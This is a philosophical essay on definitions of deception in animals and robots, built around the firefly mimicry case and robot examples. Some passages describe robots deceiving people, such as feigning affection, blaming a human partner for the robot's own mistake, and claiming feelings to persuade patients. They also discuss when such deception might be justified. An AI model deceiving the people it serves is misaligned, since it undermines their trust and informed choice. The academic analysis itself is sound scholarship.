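More recent classifications of robot deception are based on what the robot misrepresents. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), distinguishes deception about the outside world, about the robot's superficial state (for example, when it feigns affection), and about its hidden state (for example, when its eyes look away while a concealed camera keeps recording). In any of these categories, the misleading signal can be speech, behaviour or appearance. Danaher says that deception usually benefits the deceiver and sometimes both parties, but doesn't classify it by beneficiary.

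Esposito and colleagues keep the beneficiary as a category. Their systematic review narrowed 439 search records to 16 studies, with 2,663 participants in total. They first separate deception about the outside world from deception about the robot itself, then add Shim and Arkin's distinctions and those of Bell and Whaley. They left out studies of robots deceiving other robots because these can't show how people respond.

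The classification also needed a "neutral" category for deception that benefits neither the robot nor the person. In one such study, a robot gave players wrong suggestions in a memory game so that researchers could measure the players' trust. The researchers gained data from this, so the deception was neutral only for the robot and the player. The soft robot's camouflage raised the same problem, because it also benefited a third party.

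The review offers some evidence that people care who benefits from a deception. Trust fell when a robot blamed a human partner for its own mistake, and after the neutral deceptions. But it rose in one study where a robot feigned feelings or preferences to encourage people to exercise. In another, where a robot secretly evened out the wins in a game, trust depended on whether players met the honest or the deceptive version first. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only one to four studies of each type of deception and they measured trust in different ways.

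*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) sorts machines by how human they claim to be. Level 0 machines make no such claim. A Level 1 machine has humanlike features but reminds users that it is only a machine. A Level 2 machine also implies that it has intentions of its own, and a Level 3 machine claims to have a self, with feelings or desires. Unlike Shim and Arkin, Babel and colleagues expressly decline to separate behaviour from appearance.

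Their levels measure something different from Mitchell's, although the two sets look a little alike. A robot vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" is at their Level 3 because it claims to have feelings, but it is at Mitchell's level one if it plays a recording every time it starts. The framework is of little use for nonhuman targets, since a sheep won't be misled by a robot's use of the word "I".

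Babel and colleagues do not classify deception by who benefits, but the beneficiary matters when they discuss which levels are permissible. They suggest that Level 2 might be justified for an exercise coach, and Level 3 in rare cases such as persuading a patient to take essential medication. In both examples, the deception is meant to benefit the person deceived.

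## Whether deception requires a winner and a loser

Under several current definitions, an act is deception only if the one deceived loses by it, so nobody can deceive an animal or a robot for its own good. The other-oriented half of Shim and Arkin's taxonomy would then necessarily be empty. Birch finds that a slight majority of recent definitions rule out altruistic deception.

The dispute is over whether deception requires the deceiver to gain (the *sender-benefit condition*) and the receiver to lose (the *receiver-harm condition*). A definition can include both conditions, one or neither. The *Photuris* firefly, a core example for biologists, is a good test of all these definitions.

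### The firefly in numbers

Suppose a *Photinus* male is flying over a meadow. In this invented example, the chance that a female of his own genus is nearby is 0.2, the chance of a *Photuris* predator is 0.1, and the chance of neither is 0.7. Suppose also that both kinds of female always flash and nothing else does. The male then sees a flash on three occasions in ten, two from mates and one from a predator. Given a flash, the probabilities become 2/3 for a mate, 1/3 for a predator and 0 for neither.

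Skyrms measures a signal's information about a state as log₂(P(state given signal) / P(state)). This is positive if the signal makes the state more probable and negative if it makes the state less probable. When the flash comes from a predator, the results are:

- for the predator, which is there: log₂((1/3) / 0.1) ≈ 1.74 bits
- for a mate, which is not there: log₂((2/3) / 0.2) ≈ 1.74 bits

The flash raises the probability of the truth and of a false alternative by the same factor. In Skyrms's sense, a signal misinforms if it raises the probability of any state other than the actual one, so the predator misinforms the male.

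However, the figures are the same when a *Photinus* female gives the flash. Her flash raises the probability of a predator from 0.1 to 1/3 although no predator is there, so she misinforms the male too. The difference is that the *Photinus* female mates with him when he arrives, whereas the predatory female eats him.

### Definitions that require a loser

Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, from *Animal Signals* (2003), starts with a signal that animals give in more than one circumstance and that always gets the same response. The response usually benefits the receiver, but deception can occur if in another circumstance it benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The firefly fits this definition exactly. Because the definition doesn't mention truth or probability, it depends heavily on the receiver's loss. Birch points out that without this condition, it would include any signal that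 animals use in two situations to everyone's benefit.

In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms calls misinformation deception if it is sent systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. He judges gain and loss by comparison with what would have happened if the receiver had known the true state. A male firefly who knew that a predator was flashing would have stayed away, so the predator gains a meal and he loses his life. An honest flash from a mate is not deceptive, because the male would have come even if he had known who was flashing, so neither has gained or lost.

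Skyrms accepts that one could argue over whether to require that deception harm the receiver, but adds, "I do not think that much hangs on the choice." He suggests calling deception "strong" if it harms the receiver and "weak" otherwise. The choice matters a great deal for other-oriented deception, however, because only weak deception could leave the receiver better off.

McWhirter, in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016), keeps both payoff conditions but replaces misinformation with *misuse*. If every sender in a population uses a message in the same way, receivers will have adapted to that use, so McWhirter does not count it as deception. A sender misuses a message if the actual state is more probable, and some non-actual state less probable, given the message from this sender than given the same message from an average one. Receivers would then be closer to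 the truth if they knew who had sent the message. If the male knew that a flash came from a *Photuris* female, the probability of a predator would be 1 instead of 1/3, so she misuses the flash. By the same test the *Photinus* female misuses it too, since knowing that it came from her would raise the probability of a mate from 2/3 to 1, so again only the payoffs distinguish the two cases.

This result also depends on treating all the females as one population. Artiga and Paternotte note that McWhirter's account covers only signals exchanged within a population. If *Photuris* females form a population of their own, they all use the flash in the same way and the misuse disappears. Their main objection is that the account ignores the history of a behaviour. If a mutation suddenly made some animals misuse a call, the animals would meet McWhirter's conditions whenever they happened to gain. But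 the call's effect on receivers would have played no part in the spread of the behaviour, so Artiga and Paternotte regard this case as a collective error.

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2018), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, require a false message as well as a gain and a loss. They work out what a signal means from its payoffs. Its content is roughly the set of states in which the receiver's response leaves both parties better off than the receiver's best choice without a signal would. The flash would then mean "a mate", because when a predator sends it, only the predator does better. Birch objects that this account gives signals content only when the population is at an evolutionary equilibrium, whereas deception also happens away from equilibrium. He is also puzzled that it requires harm at all, since the usual reason for requiring harm is to avoid deciding whether a signal is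 false.

### The argument from payoffs

The case for defining deception by gain and loss can be set out in six steps:

1. Animals and simple machines can deceive without intending anything.
2. Misinformation is not sufficient for deception, because errors and honest but ambiguous signals also misinform.
3. In people, the intention to mislead separates deception from both, but a firefly has no such intention.
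4. False content might separate them instead, but most animal signals have no definite content that could be true or false.
5. Payoffs can do it. Every animal has them, and observers can in principle measure them.
6. Deception is therefore misinformation that systematically benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

The premises show that payoffs can separate deception from other misinformation, but it does not follow that only payoffs can. The argument also treats the two payoff conditions as a pair, although they solve different problems.

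Requiring the sender to gain separates deception from error. Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain that if a misleading signal benefits its sender, selection or learning will reinforce it, so it is no accident that the receiver is misled. They add that the receiver's loss plays no part in this explanation. Harm to the receiver alone would be a poor test of deception. Michael Lachmann and Carl Bergstrom call a message deceptive if its information has negative value for the receiver, but McWhirter objects that this would count senders as deceivers even when their mistakes harm themselves too.

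Requiring that the receiver lose keeps honest ambiguity from counting as deception. If an animal has a single alarm call for hawks and snakes, its call raises the probability of a snake even when it is warning of a hawk. Birch calls this an *information bottleneck*, in which there are more states than signals and the sender is doing the best it can with the signals it has. The warning may benefit both the sender and its relatives, so it might count as deceptive under a definition that required only misinformation and a gain for the sender.

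Either condition could therefore be dropped if something else did its work.

### Deception without a loser

A white lie still deceives when it does the listener good. Fallis and Lewis use this to argue against the receiver-harm condition. So do Artiga and Paternotte, who also give examples from animals. A bird that mistakes a stick insect for a twig loses nothing if other prey is plentiful and just as nourishing. At Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, a chimpanzee called Yeroen hurt his hand in a fight with a rival, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, this would be a clear case of deception, although nobody knows whether Nikkie would have gained from an attack.

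Birch also rejects the receiver-harm condition, because he thinks it misdirects research. He does not object that it excludes white lies, since he thinks biologists can give "deception" a technical sense, as they do with "altruism" and "spite", whatever people ordinarily mean by it. In his view, biologists who expect deception to harm its target are unlikely to find deception that helps its target. If they do find some, they will describe it in other terms, which hides its resemblance to harmful deception. He believes this has happened with pied babblers, which lead their young away from danger with a call the young associate with food.

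Harmful deception is still worth distinguishing because selection favours receivers that see through it, and this in turn favours better deceivers. Deception that helps receivers creates no such pressure. Biologists who study these arms races need a word for harmful deception, but Skyrms's "strong deception" would do. Artiga and Paternotte similarly accept that gain and loss are useful for spotting deception in the field, because false information tends to make animals choose badly, but they don't think a useful sign belongs in the definition.

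William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki had already dropped the requirement that the receiver lose in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005). On their definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. A male *Photinus* firefly's approach would be appropriate if the flash meant "a mate is here", so the flash is deceptive when a predator sends it.

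Birch objects that the signal need not actually have that meaning. Running away would be an appropriate response to an alarm call if the call meant that a car full of poachers was coming. So whenever the caller benefits and there are no poachers, the call would count as deceptive, even if there really is a leopard. The obvious fix is to use the call's actual meaning, but the definition would then require a theory of what animal signals mean, which the appeal to payoffs was supposed to avoid.

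### Whether the sender must gain

Searcy and Nowicki kept the sender-benefit condition, and Fallis and Lewis defend it but show that it is hard to state correctly. In one of their invented games, a sender in a certain state gets 0 if she sends a signal that reveals the truth, 4 if she sends a particular misleading signal, and 12 if she sends a signal that tells the receiver nothing. She sends each of the three some of the time. The misleading signal satisfies Skyrms's condition because 4 is more than the 0 she would get if the receiver knew the truth. But 4 is less than her average payoff of 4.5 in that state, so selection would make the signal rarer. Her gain therefore doesn't explain why she sends it and may be accidental.

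The condition can also exclude too much. In another of their games, a sender would get a payoff of 10 if the receiver knew the truth, but she has too few signals to tell him. Her usual signal brings her 2 and a misleading one brings her 5. Selection favours the misleading signal, so its use is not accidental. Yet on Skyrms's test the sender doesn't benefit, because 5 is less than 10.

An animal may also mislead its relatives in a way that helps them but harms itself. Fallis and Lewis count the spread of the sender's genes as a benefit to the sender, which lets them accept such altruistic deception. Birch shows that this depends on the measure of fitness. If fitness means an animal's own survival and offspring, an altruist loses by definition, so the condition that the sender must benefit excludes altruistic deception. *Inclusive fitness* also includes effects on relatives, so it allows for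 altruism, but it is hard to calculate in signalling games without counting some benefits twice.

This solution doesn't work for robots, because they have no genes. If one robot misleads another purely for the other's good, the deception meets the condition only if the designers' or owner's benefit counts as the deceiving robot's own, which raises the same difficulty as with the physiotherapy robot.

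If the only reason to require that the sender gains is to rule out accidental signals, a weaker requirement should be enough. Something must explain why the sender keeps misleading others, but it need not be the sender's gain.

### Misleading as loss of accuracy

Fallis and Lewis also reject Skyrms's account of misinformation. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under a given cup changes from 1/3 to 1/2 for each of the first two cups and to 0 for the third. One of the first two cups is also empty, and its probability has risen, so on Skyrms's account you have been misinformed. But you know more than before, because you have ruled out a false possibility.

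Skyrms's account has the even odder result that a change in your probabilities and its reversal can both misinform you. Suppose the ball is under the first cup, and evidence changes your probabilities for the three cups from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This misinforms you because it makes the second cup, which is empty, more probable. Evidence that restored the original probabilities would also misinform you, because it would make the third cup, which is also empty, more probable.

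Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. Philosophers and statisticians have several measures of accuracy. The *Brier score* is the sum of the squared differences between the probability of each state and its true value, which is 1 for the actual state and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. When a predator is flashing at the male, the scores are:

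- before the flash: (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² = 1.34
- after the flash: (2/3 − 0)² + (1/3 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² ≈ 0.89

So the predator's flash makes the male's probabilities more accurate. It rules out the possibility that neither kind of female is there, and leaves a mate twice as likely as a predator. Skyrms himself remarks that the flash can be thought of as meaning "I am the kind who sends this signal", which is true.

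Fallis and Lewis accept that, on their account, the flash is neither misleading nor deceptive at equilibrium, although they grant that it is sneaky. They could have avoided this conclusion by counting it as deception merely to prevent someone from learning the truth, but they regard that as keeping the receiver in the dark rather than deceiving them. The LessWrong post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* compares their position to that of an executive who wonders whether a lie is still a lie when everyone knows about it.

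Birch thinks a definition that excludes such a standard example is out of step with biology. Fallis and Lewis can answer that the flash was deceptive when the mimicry first evolved. If only one predator in ten flashes, the probability that a flash comes from a mate is about 0.95, and the probability that it comes from a predator is about 0.05. When it comes from a predator, the male's Brier score rises from 1.34 to about 1.81, so he is misled. On this view, the mimics stop deceiving males once enough of them flash, even though they eat more males than before.

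Birch also objects that measures of accuracy can disagree. They do so in the firefly case if a third of predators flash. A flash then makes the probability of a mate 6/7 and that of a predator 1/7. When a predator sends it, the Brier score worsens from 1.34 to about 1.47. But the *logarithmic rule* considers only the probability of the actual state, which has risen from 0.10 to about 0.14, so it shows an improvement. The flash therefore misleads the male according to the Brier score but informs him according to the logarithmic rule. Fallis and Lewis accept that nobody has settled which measure is right, and say that the measures agree in most cases. Birch doubts that biologists could apply any of them in the field.

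Some signals count as deceptive at equilibrium when deception is judged by accuracy. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, the females of an invented species live on land, in water or in both, and their signals influence where males take them to mate. Amphibious females sometimes send the signal that land-dwelling females usually send. That signal lowers the probability that the female is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9 and raises the probability that she lives on land from 1/3 to 7/9. The signal is clearly misleading, and no female could do better by changing her signals.

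Fallis and Lewis use the same game against a proposal by Peter Godfrey-Smith, which doesn't mention payoffs either. He classes a use of a signal as deceptive if it would undermine communication by becoming more common, and distinguishes such uses from those that help to stabilise communication. But amphibious females could send the misleading signal every time and the males' best response would not change, so this deception wouldn't undermine communication.

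### Function and strategy instead of gain

Artiga and Paternotte don't require the sender to gain or the receiver to lose. They define deception by its function, which is to cause a misinformative state or to keep the receiver from acquiring some piece of information. This definition excludes error. The sender need not gain, because a trait can also have such a function through benefits to the sender's relatives.

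One objection is that deceptive traits may not last long enough to acquire functions, since receivers keep evolving ways to detect them. Artiga and Paternotte reply that only recent selection matters. Some male scorpion flies mimic females to get the insects that other males offer as courtship gifts. Their mimicry is an adaptation even though the mimics never take over the whole population.

Birch's objection is more serious. Artiga and Paternotte don't commit to any one account of a misinformative state, but if they used Skyrms's, they would have to count honest signals as deceptive whenever there is a bottleneck. For example, the *Photinus* female's flash exists because it puts males into an internal state that makes them approach. Given that state, the probability of a predator is 1/3 instead of 0.1, so the state is misinformative in Skyrms's sense. Because her flash has the function of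 producing that state, she would count as a deceiver.

To exclude cases like this, Birch looks at why the receiver responds. On his definition, a signal that an animal sends in some actual state is deceptive if and only if it meets four conditions:

- **(a)** The signal produces some behaviour in the receiver.
- **(b)** The receiver behaves this way because doing so benefits receivers in a different state, which the signal makes more probable, and not because it benefits them in the actual one.
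- **(c)** The sender sends the signal in the actual state as part of a strategy.
- **(d)** Selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that the receiver's behaviour brings in the actual state.

In condition (b), a receiver responds "because" of a benefit if that benefit influenced the past natural selection or learning that produced the response. Males fly towards flashes because earlier males who did so found mates, not because any of them gained from meeting a predator. The *Photuris* flash raises the probability of a mate from 0.2 to 2/3, females send it regularly, and selection has maintained it because it brings them food. It therefore meets all four conditions, even though it makes the male's probabilities more accurate. The *Photinus* female's flash fails condition (b), because males approach it for the benefit they get in that situation. An alarm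 call for both hawks and snakes also fails it if receivers respond because doing so has helped them against both.

None of the conditions specifies who receives the payoffs in (d). They may go to the sender, the receiver or a relative, so altruistic deception is at least possible.

Birch's definition covers only signals. He deliberately leaves out fixed camouflage, so the definition can't apply to deception in general. For this reason, Krstić argues in *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception* that Artiga and Paternotte's definition is currently the best available.

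The definition also requires the receiver to respond. Suppose the charging robot's lamp wrongly signals "occupied" to a robot that was going to drive past anyway. That robot stores a false record, but its behaviour doesn't change. For Birch this isn't deception, because he takes "deceive" to imply success in producing a response. One could just as well say that the deception succeeded when the robot stored the false record.

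### Mimicry and false content

Fallis and Lewis (2021) return to the firefly problem in *Animal deception and the content of signals* and reach a different conclusion. They still hold that the receiver of a mimic's signal learns something true, that it is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. But they now offer a new account of propositional content (what a signal represents as being the case) and argue that it explains how the mimic misleads and deceives the receiver.

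For this to work, the flash can't just mean "a mate or a predator", because it would then be true whoever sent it. There are several ways to narrow its meaning. Birch proposed in 2014 taking the meaning from the nearest equilibrium at which every state has its own signal. Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett proposed in 2019 taking it only from the part of the game in which sender and receiver have common interests. On both accounts the flash should mean "a mate", since mating is what makes it worthwhile for males to respond. A predator's flash would then be false, even though it makes the male's probabilities more accurate, improving his Brier score from 1.34 to 0.89.

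Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, use false content to repair their own definition. They argue that deception is a kind of mimicry, reversing the view common among biologists that mimicry is a kind of deception. On their account, a trait mimics a model if its function is to produce the same representation in the receiver as the model would, by partly copying the model. The mimicry is deceptive if its function is to produce that representation when it is false. The *Photuris* flash copies the *Photinus* flash, and its function is to make the male represent a mate that isn't there.

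This answers Birch's objection, because an honest but ambiguous signal doesn't have the function of producing a false representation. It also separates two kinds of insect mimicry. The harmless dronefly has the colours of a honeybee, so it makes predators represent a bee that isn't there. Monarch and viceroy butterflies resemble each other, but both taste bad. A predator can't tell which one it is seeing, but neither butterfly makes it represent anything false. Artiga and Paternotte call this hiding the truth, which they no longer regard as sufficient for deception.

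The definition covers traits that aren't signals, such as a stick insect's shape. It also doesn't require the model, the thing being imitated, to exist. One caterpillar looks like a snake, but not like any particular species of snake, and a liar can imitate an honest speaker by saying a sentence that nobody has said before.

Camouflage is harder to classify. A moth that matches tree bark may cause a bird to continue representing, falsely, that no prey is around. But if the bird had no representation of prey, it has only failed to acquire a true one, and the moth hasn't deceived it. Whether the moth deceives the bird therefore depends on the bird's mind, which an observer may be unable to assess.

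The account's main drawback is that it applies only to receivers that have representations, although Artiga and Paternotte use the word very broadly. On one theory they mention, an animal represents a mate if it has an internal mechanism whose function is to enter a certain state when a mate is present. A firefly could easily meet this standard, and so could a robot with a variable that its programmer meant to be true only when a charging station is occupied. It is less clear whether bacteria, which also exchange signals, have representations. If they don't, Artiga and Paternotte would say that they only seem to deceive one another.

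This definition requires neither gain nor loss, but Artiga and Paternotte admit that every known mimic benefits from its mimicry. They think altruistic mimicry without signals is conceivable but expect that it almost never occurs in nature.

### The robot on the wet floor

Engineers can build a robot whose false signals benefit only the receiver, which evolution rarely produces. Suppose the warehouse robot's false report of a blocked corridor keeps the second robot off a wet floor, as intended, and only the second robot benefits. The definitions classify this case and the two fireflies as follows, with an engineer's design taking the place of natural selection where necessary.

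| Definition | Predator's flash | Honest female's flash | Robot's false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynard Smith and Harper | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive: nobody loses |
| Skyrms, strong deception | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive: nobody loses |
| McWhirter | Deceptive, if both kinds of female form one population | Not deceptive | Not deceptive: nobody loses |
| Shea and colleagues | Deceptive at equilibrium | Not deceptive | Not deceptive: nobody loses |
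| Searcy and Nowicki | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive: the sender gains nothing |
| Fallis and Lewis, using accuracy | Not deceptive at equilibrium | Not deceptive | Not deceptive: the sender gains nothing |
| Artiga and Paternotte, with Skyrms's misinformation | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Artiga and Paternotte, with false content | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Birch | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |

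The robot's report is false, it comes from a rule that an engineer wrote to mislead, and it works only because the second robot treats it as genuine. If the same rule served to keep the corridor clear for the first robot, the report could easily count as deceptive under all but one of these definitions, and it would count under the remaining one too if false reports were rare enough to mislead. It seems arbitrary to deny that the report is deceptive only because the second robot benefits. Birch's definition and the false-content version of Artiga and Paternotte's avoid this problem, and they also classify both fireflies correctly.

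On both definitions, however, deception that benefits the mark could end itself. Suppose the second robot learns from experience, and that it avoids a fall whenever it responds to a report of a blocked corridor by taking the detour when the floor is wet. If avoiding falls reinforces this response, the robot will eventually take the detour partly because detours help on wet floors, and condition (b) of Birch's definition will no longer hold. The report may also have come to mean "blocked or unsafe", in which case it is true. Deception of this kind can last only if the mark doesn't learn from the benefit, or if new marks without that experience keep arriving.

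## Four combinations of gain and loss

Deceptions fall into four classes if we record separately whether the deceiver and the mark each gain or lose. Both gain, for example, when a false signal prevents a collision between them, and both lose when it sends them down the same dead end. Shim and Arkin's second question leaves out these two classes, because its only possible answers are that the deception benefits the robot or that it benefits the mark.

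Erat and Gneezy (2011), in *White Lies*, sort human lies by how they change what the liar and the listener end up with. White lies help the listener and black lies harm them. Artiga and Paternotte apply the same classification to animals, using biologists' existing terms for social behaviour.

| | Deceiver gains | Deceiver loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Mark gains** | Pareto white lie; in animals, mutualistic deception | Altruistic white lie; in animals, altruistic deception |
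| **Mark loses** | Selfish black lie; in animals, selfish deception | Spiteful black lie; in animals, spiteful deception |

The term "Pareto" comes from economics, where a Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The drongo's theft is selfish deception. Artiga and Paternotte suggest, as an example of a spiteful black lie, a damaging false rumour whose author risks becoming known as a gossip.

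### Lies that pay both sides

In Erat and Gneezy's experiment, the experimenters told one player, the sender, that a die had come up 2. The sender then sent the other player, the receiver, a message of the form "The number rolled was X", which could be true or false. The receiver, who knew nothing else about the roll, picked a number from 1 to 6. If the receiver picked 2, both players got $20, and otherwise both got $30. Only the sender knew these amounts. A lie that the receiver believed would earn each of them an extra $10, yet 35% of senders told the truth.

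In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people dislike lying in itself, even when it harms neither player. They also found that some people would tell an altruistic white lie that cost them a little and helped the other player a lot. Women were less likely than men to lie at the other player's expense, but more likely to tell an altruistic lie.

Vanberg (2015), in *Who never tells a lie?*, objects that the 35% may have told the truth to get the higher payment, rather than to avoid a beneficial lie. A sender who expected the receiver to distrust the message would tell the truth so that the receiver would pick another number and both would get $30. The instructions may have encouraged this by mentioning the money connected to each "message", although the payments depended on the number the receiver picked. A sender could easily have thought from this wording that the receiver knew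 a wrong guess paid more.

Vanberg ran two new experiments to remove this doubt. In one, 36 students played eight rounds in fixed pairs and swapped roles after four. Everyone knew that both members of a pair would earn the same amount, either €6 or €12 each, but only the sender knew whether a right or a wrong guess would earn them the €12. In the other experiment, receivers could first say whether they intended to follow the message, and no sender told the truth. Vanberg found no evidence of a pure aversion to lying in either experiment. For a later version of the paper, Vanberg repeated Erat and Gneezy's experiment, and most senders who told the truth said they had expected the receiver not to follow their message.

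The 35% figure is therefore poor evidence about what people think of lying. The dispute also complicates the grid, because the payoffs depend on what the receiver does, not just on what the deceiver says. A lie has no effect if the receiver ignores it, and a true message that the receiver disbelieves can earn both players the same $30 as a successful white lie.

In experiments, Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) observed that people also deceive when they have no conflict of interest with the other player. The paper attributes this to senders who lie to stop the receiver from earning more than they do. A lie of this kind that costs the sender money is spiteful if payoffs are measured in money, but it could count as selfish if the sender prefers equality to the money.

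### The animal versions

Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal examples of mutualistic, altruistic or spiteful deception, so they invented one of each.

Their mutualistic case is based on a parasitic fluke that makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow eats it. In the invented version, some organisms move dead ants to where cows will eat them, then multiply inside the cow and help its digestion. The cow therefore gains from eating an ant that has no food value. However, this is deception only if the cow takes the ant for food, rather than swallowing it along with the grass.

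In the altruistic case, a mutation lets a few monkeys or birds spot a predator that the rest of their group misses. They warn the others with an existing alarm call for a different predator. The others flee in a way that doesn't quite suit the danger but is better than anything else they would have done, while the caller draws the predator's attention to itself. The trait could spread if it saved enough of the caller's relatives. One might object that the call isn't deceptive because it has come to mean "one of these two predators is near", which is true. Artiga and Paternotte reply that the escape is not adapted to the new predator, but this answer may hold only temporarily. On Birch's definition, the call would stop being deceptive once selection maintained the response partly because it saved animals from the new predator.

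The spiteful case concerns red fire ants, which sometimes kill queens that lack a gene the ants carry. Artiga and Paternotte imagine an ant that marks a queen with a pheromone that normally identifies an intruder, so that other workers kill her. The pheromone leaks and harms the deceiver, and the workers lose a related queen. Such a trait would have to evolve by kin selection, through its effects on relatives that carry the same genes.

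Invented cases are enough to challenge a definition that rules out these classes, but they don't show how common the classes are. Artiga and Paternotte expect the classes to be rare, because false information usually makes animals respond poorly and traits usually spread by helping the animals that have them. They leave open whether any of the three cases could persist at equilibrium.

Birch uses a slightly different division for deception that helps the mark. It is *cooperative* if the mark benefits and selection has maintained the deceiver's strategy because of that benefit. It is *altruistic* only if it also reduces the deceiver's survival or reproduction. Cooperative deception can therefore include cases where the deceiver neither gains nor loses, which don't fit any cell in the grid.

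The same trick may be altruistic for one animal and not for another. Suppose a bird takes a small risk to lure a chick away from danger with a false signal. If the bird is the chick's parent, biologists would not normally call this altruism, because a surviving chick adds to the parent's lifetime reproductive success. If the bird is another member of the group, the trick might be altruistic, although the chick gains just as much.

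### Motive and outcome

Birch contrasts Captain Oates, the polar explorer who sacrificed himself for his companions, with a diseased ant that leaves its colony and dies alone. Oates is an altruist in the psychological sense, because he acted out of concern for others. The ant's behaviour is altruistic in the biological sense, because it harms the ant but protects the colony from infection, and has persisted under selection for that reason. Even humans sometimes tell white lies just to avoid an awkward conversation, rather than out of kindness.

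For a robot, the corresponding difference is between what its designers intended and what happens. The warehouse robot's report about the wet floor was meant to help the mark, but harmed it when the detour drained its battery. Conversely, a robot might falsely report a blocked aisle to keep the aisle for itself, and the detour might happen to save the other robot from a falling shelf. Both robots would then gain, although the designers wanted an advantage only for the first.

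Shim and Arkin's scheme and DePaulo's both classify lies by aim, so the wet-floor report would be other-oriented and the aisle report self-oriented. Erat and Gneezy classify by consequences, which makes the wet-floor report a black lie and the aisle report a Pareto white lie. Aim and consequences are harder to separate in their experiment, because senders knew beforehand what each player would gain or lose from a successful lie.

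Artiga and Paternotte's four classes are also based on outcomes, measured in fitness. Birch's cooperative class depends on why a strategy has persisted, rather than on a motive or the outcome of a single act. One lucky escape from a falling shelf would not make the aisle report cooperative, but the report could become cooperative if such escapes were common and the designers kept the rule because of them.

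### Better off than what?

Even when the outcomes are known, a deception's class can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose two warehouse robots need to recharge, and only the first knows where the two free stations are, one fast and one slow. If the first robot says nothing, the second runs out of power in the aisle and blocks the way for both. If it tells the truth, the second takes the fast station and leaves the slow one for the first. If it falsely reports that the fast station is broken, the second takes the slow one. The lie benefits both robots compared with silence, but compared with the truth it benefits the first at the second's expense.

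| First robot's report | Payoff to first robot (deceiver) | Payoff to second robot (mark) |
|---|---|---|
| False | 2 | 1 |
| True | 1 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The lie is mutualistic compared with silence, because the deceiver gains 2 and the mark gains 1, but selfish compared with the truth, because the deceiver gains 1 and the mark loses 2.

One possible baseline is what the deceiver would have done if it had been unable to lie. A robot that maximised its own payoff would have told the truth here, because 1 is more than 0. A simpler robot that could only report a fault or stay silent would have stayed silent. In Erat and Gneezy's experiment the sender had to send some message, so the natural comparison is with the truth. The monkeys in Artiga and Paternotte's altruistic case gain only in comparison with silence. If the caller had a separate call for the new predator and the others understood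 it, they would escape more effectively, so the old call would leave them worse off than the new one would.

Skyrms compares the mark's payoff with what it would have received had it known the true state. McWhirter's reconstruction, which Artiga and Paternotte set out, makes this precise. If *q* is the actual state and *R(M)* is the mark's response to signal *M*, the mark loses when

π(*q*, *R(M)*) < π(*q*, *BR(q)*),

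where π is the mark's payoff and *BR(q)* is its best possible response to that state. No response can pay more than the best one, so a mark can at most break even. On this baseline, both classes in which the mark gains are empty as a matter of arithmetic, whatever animals or robots do. Even Skyrms's weak deception can't leave the mark better off.

This baseline assumes that a mark who knew the truth would make the best use of it. Suppose the robot approaching the wet floor has no rule for wet floors. It would ignore a true report and fall, for a payoff of −10. A false report of a blocked corridor would make it take a detour, for a payoff of −1. The detour is also the best response to the truth, so on McWhirter's reconstruction the robot gains nothing from being deceived. But compared with what it would have done if told the truth, it gains 9. Deception for the mark's own good makes most sense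 when the mark would respond badly to the truth.

The truth can also hurt someone without changing what they do. For example, a patient in chemotherapy may worry if she hears that she looks ill. A white lie can spare her that worry, but the basic sender-receiver model can't represent this benefit because the mark's payoff depends only on the state and the act.

### Deceptive signals in a fair arrangement

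Martínez (2019), in *Deception as cooperation*, argues that senders and receivers care about the whole *code*, the pattern of acts in different states that their strategies jointly produce, so it is a mistake to examine the payoffs from a single signal. Martínez treats a signalling game as a problem in information theory, in which the two parties share a communication channel and each wants to minimise its own *distortion*. Distortion is how far a party's payoff falls short of the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. When interests differ, reducing one party's distortion may increase the other's.

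Martínez tests this idea on a game that Skyrms used to illustrate deception. It has three equally likely states, and the payoffs are as follows, with the sender's first:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

At one equilibrium, the sender uses the same signal in states 1 and 2, and another in state 3. A receiver who gets the shared signal can't tell state 1 from state 2. Act 3 guarantees 8, while act 1 or act 2 would bring 5 on average, so the receiver chooses act 3. In state 1, the signal has raised the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. The sender gets 10 instead of 2, and the receiver gets 8 instead of 10. Skyrms therefore counts the signal as deceptive.

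The average payoffs across all three states give a different impression:

| Arrangement | Sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|
| No signals, receiver always chooses act 2 | 4.00 | 6.67 |
| Deceptive equilibrium | 10.00 | 8.67 |
| Receiver always knows the state | 4.67 | 10.00 |
| Martínez's compromise code | 7.33 | 9.33 |

The receiver does better at the deceptive equilibrium than with no signals, but worse than with full knowledge, so whether it counts as gaining or losing again depends on the baseline.

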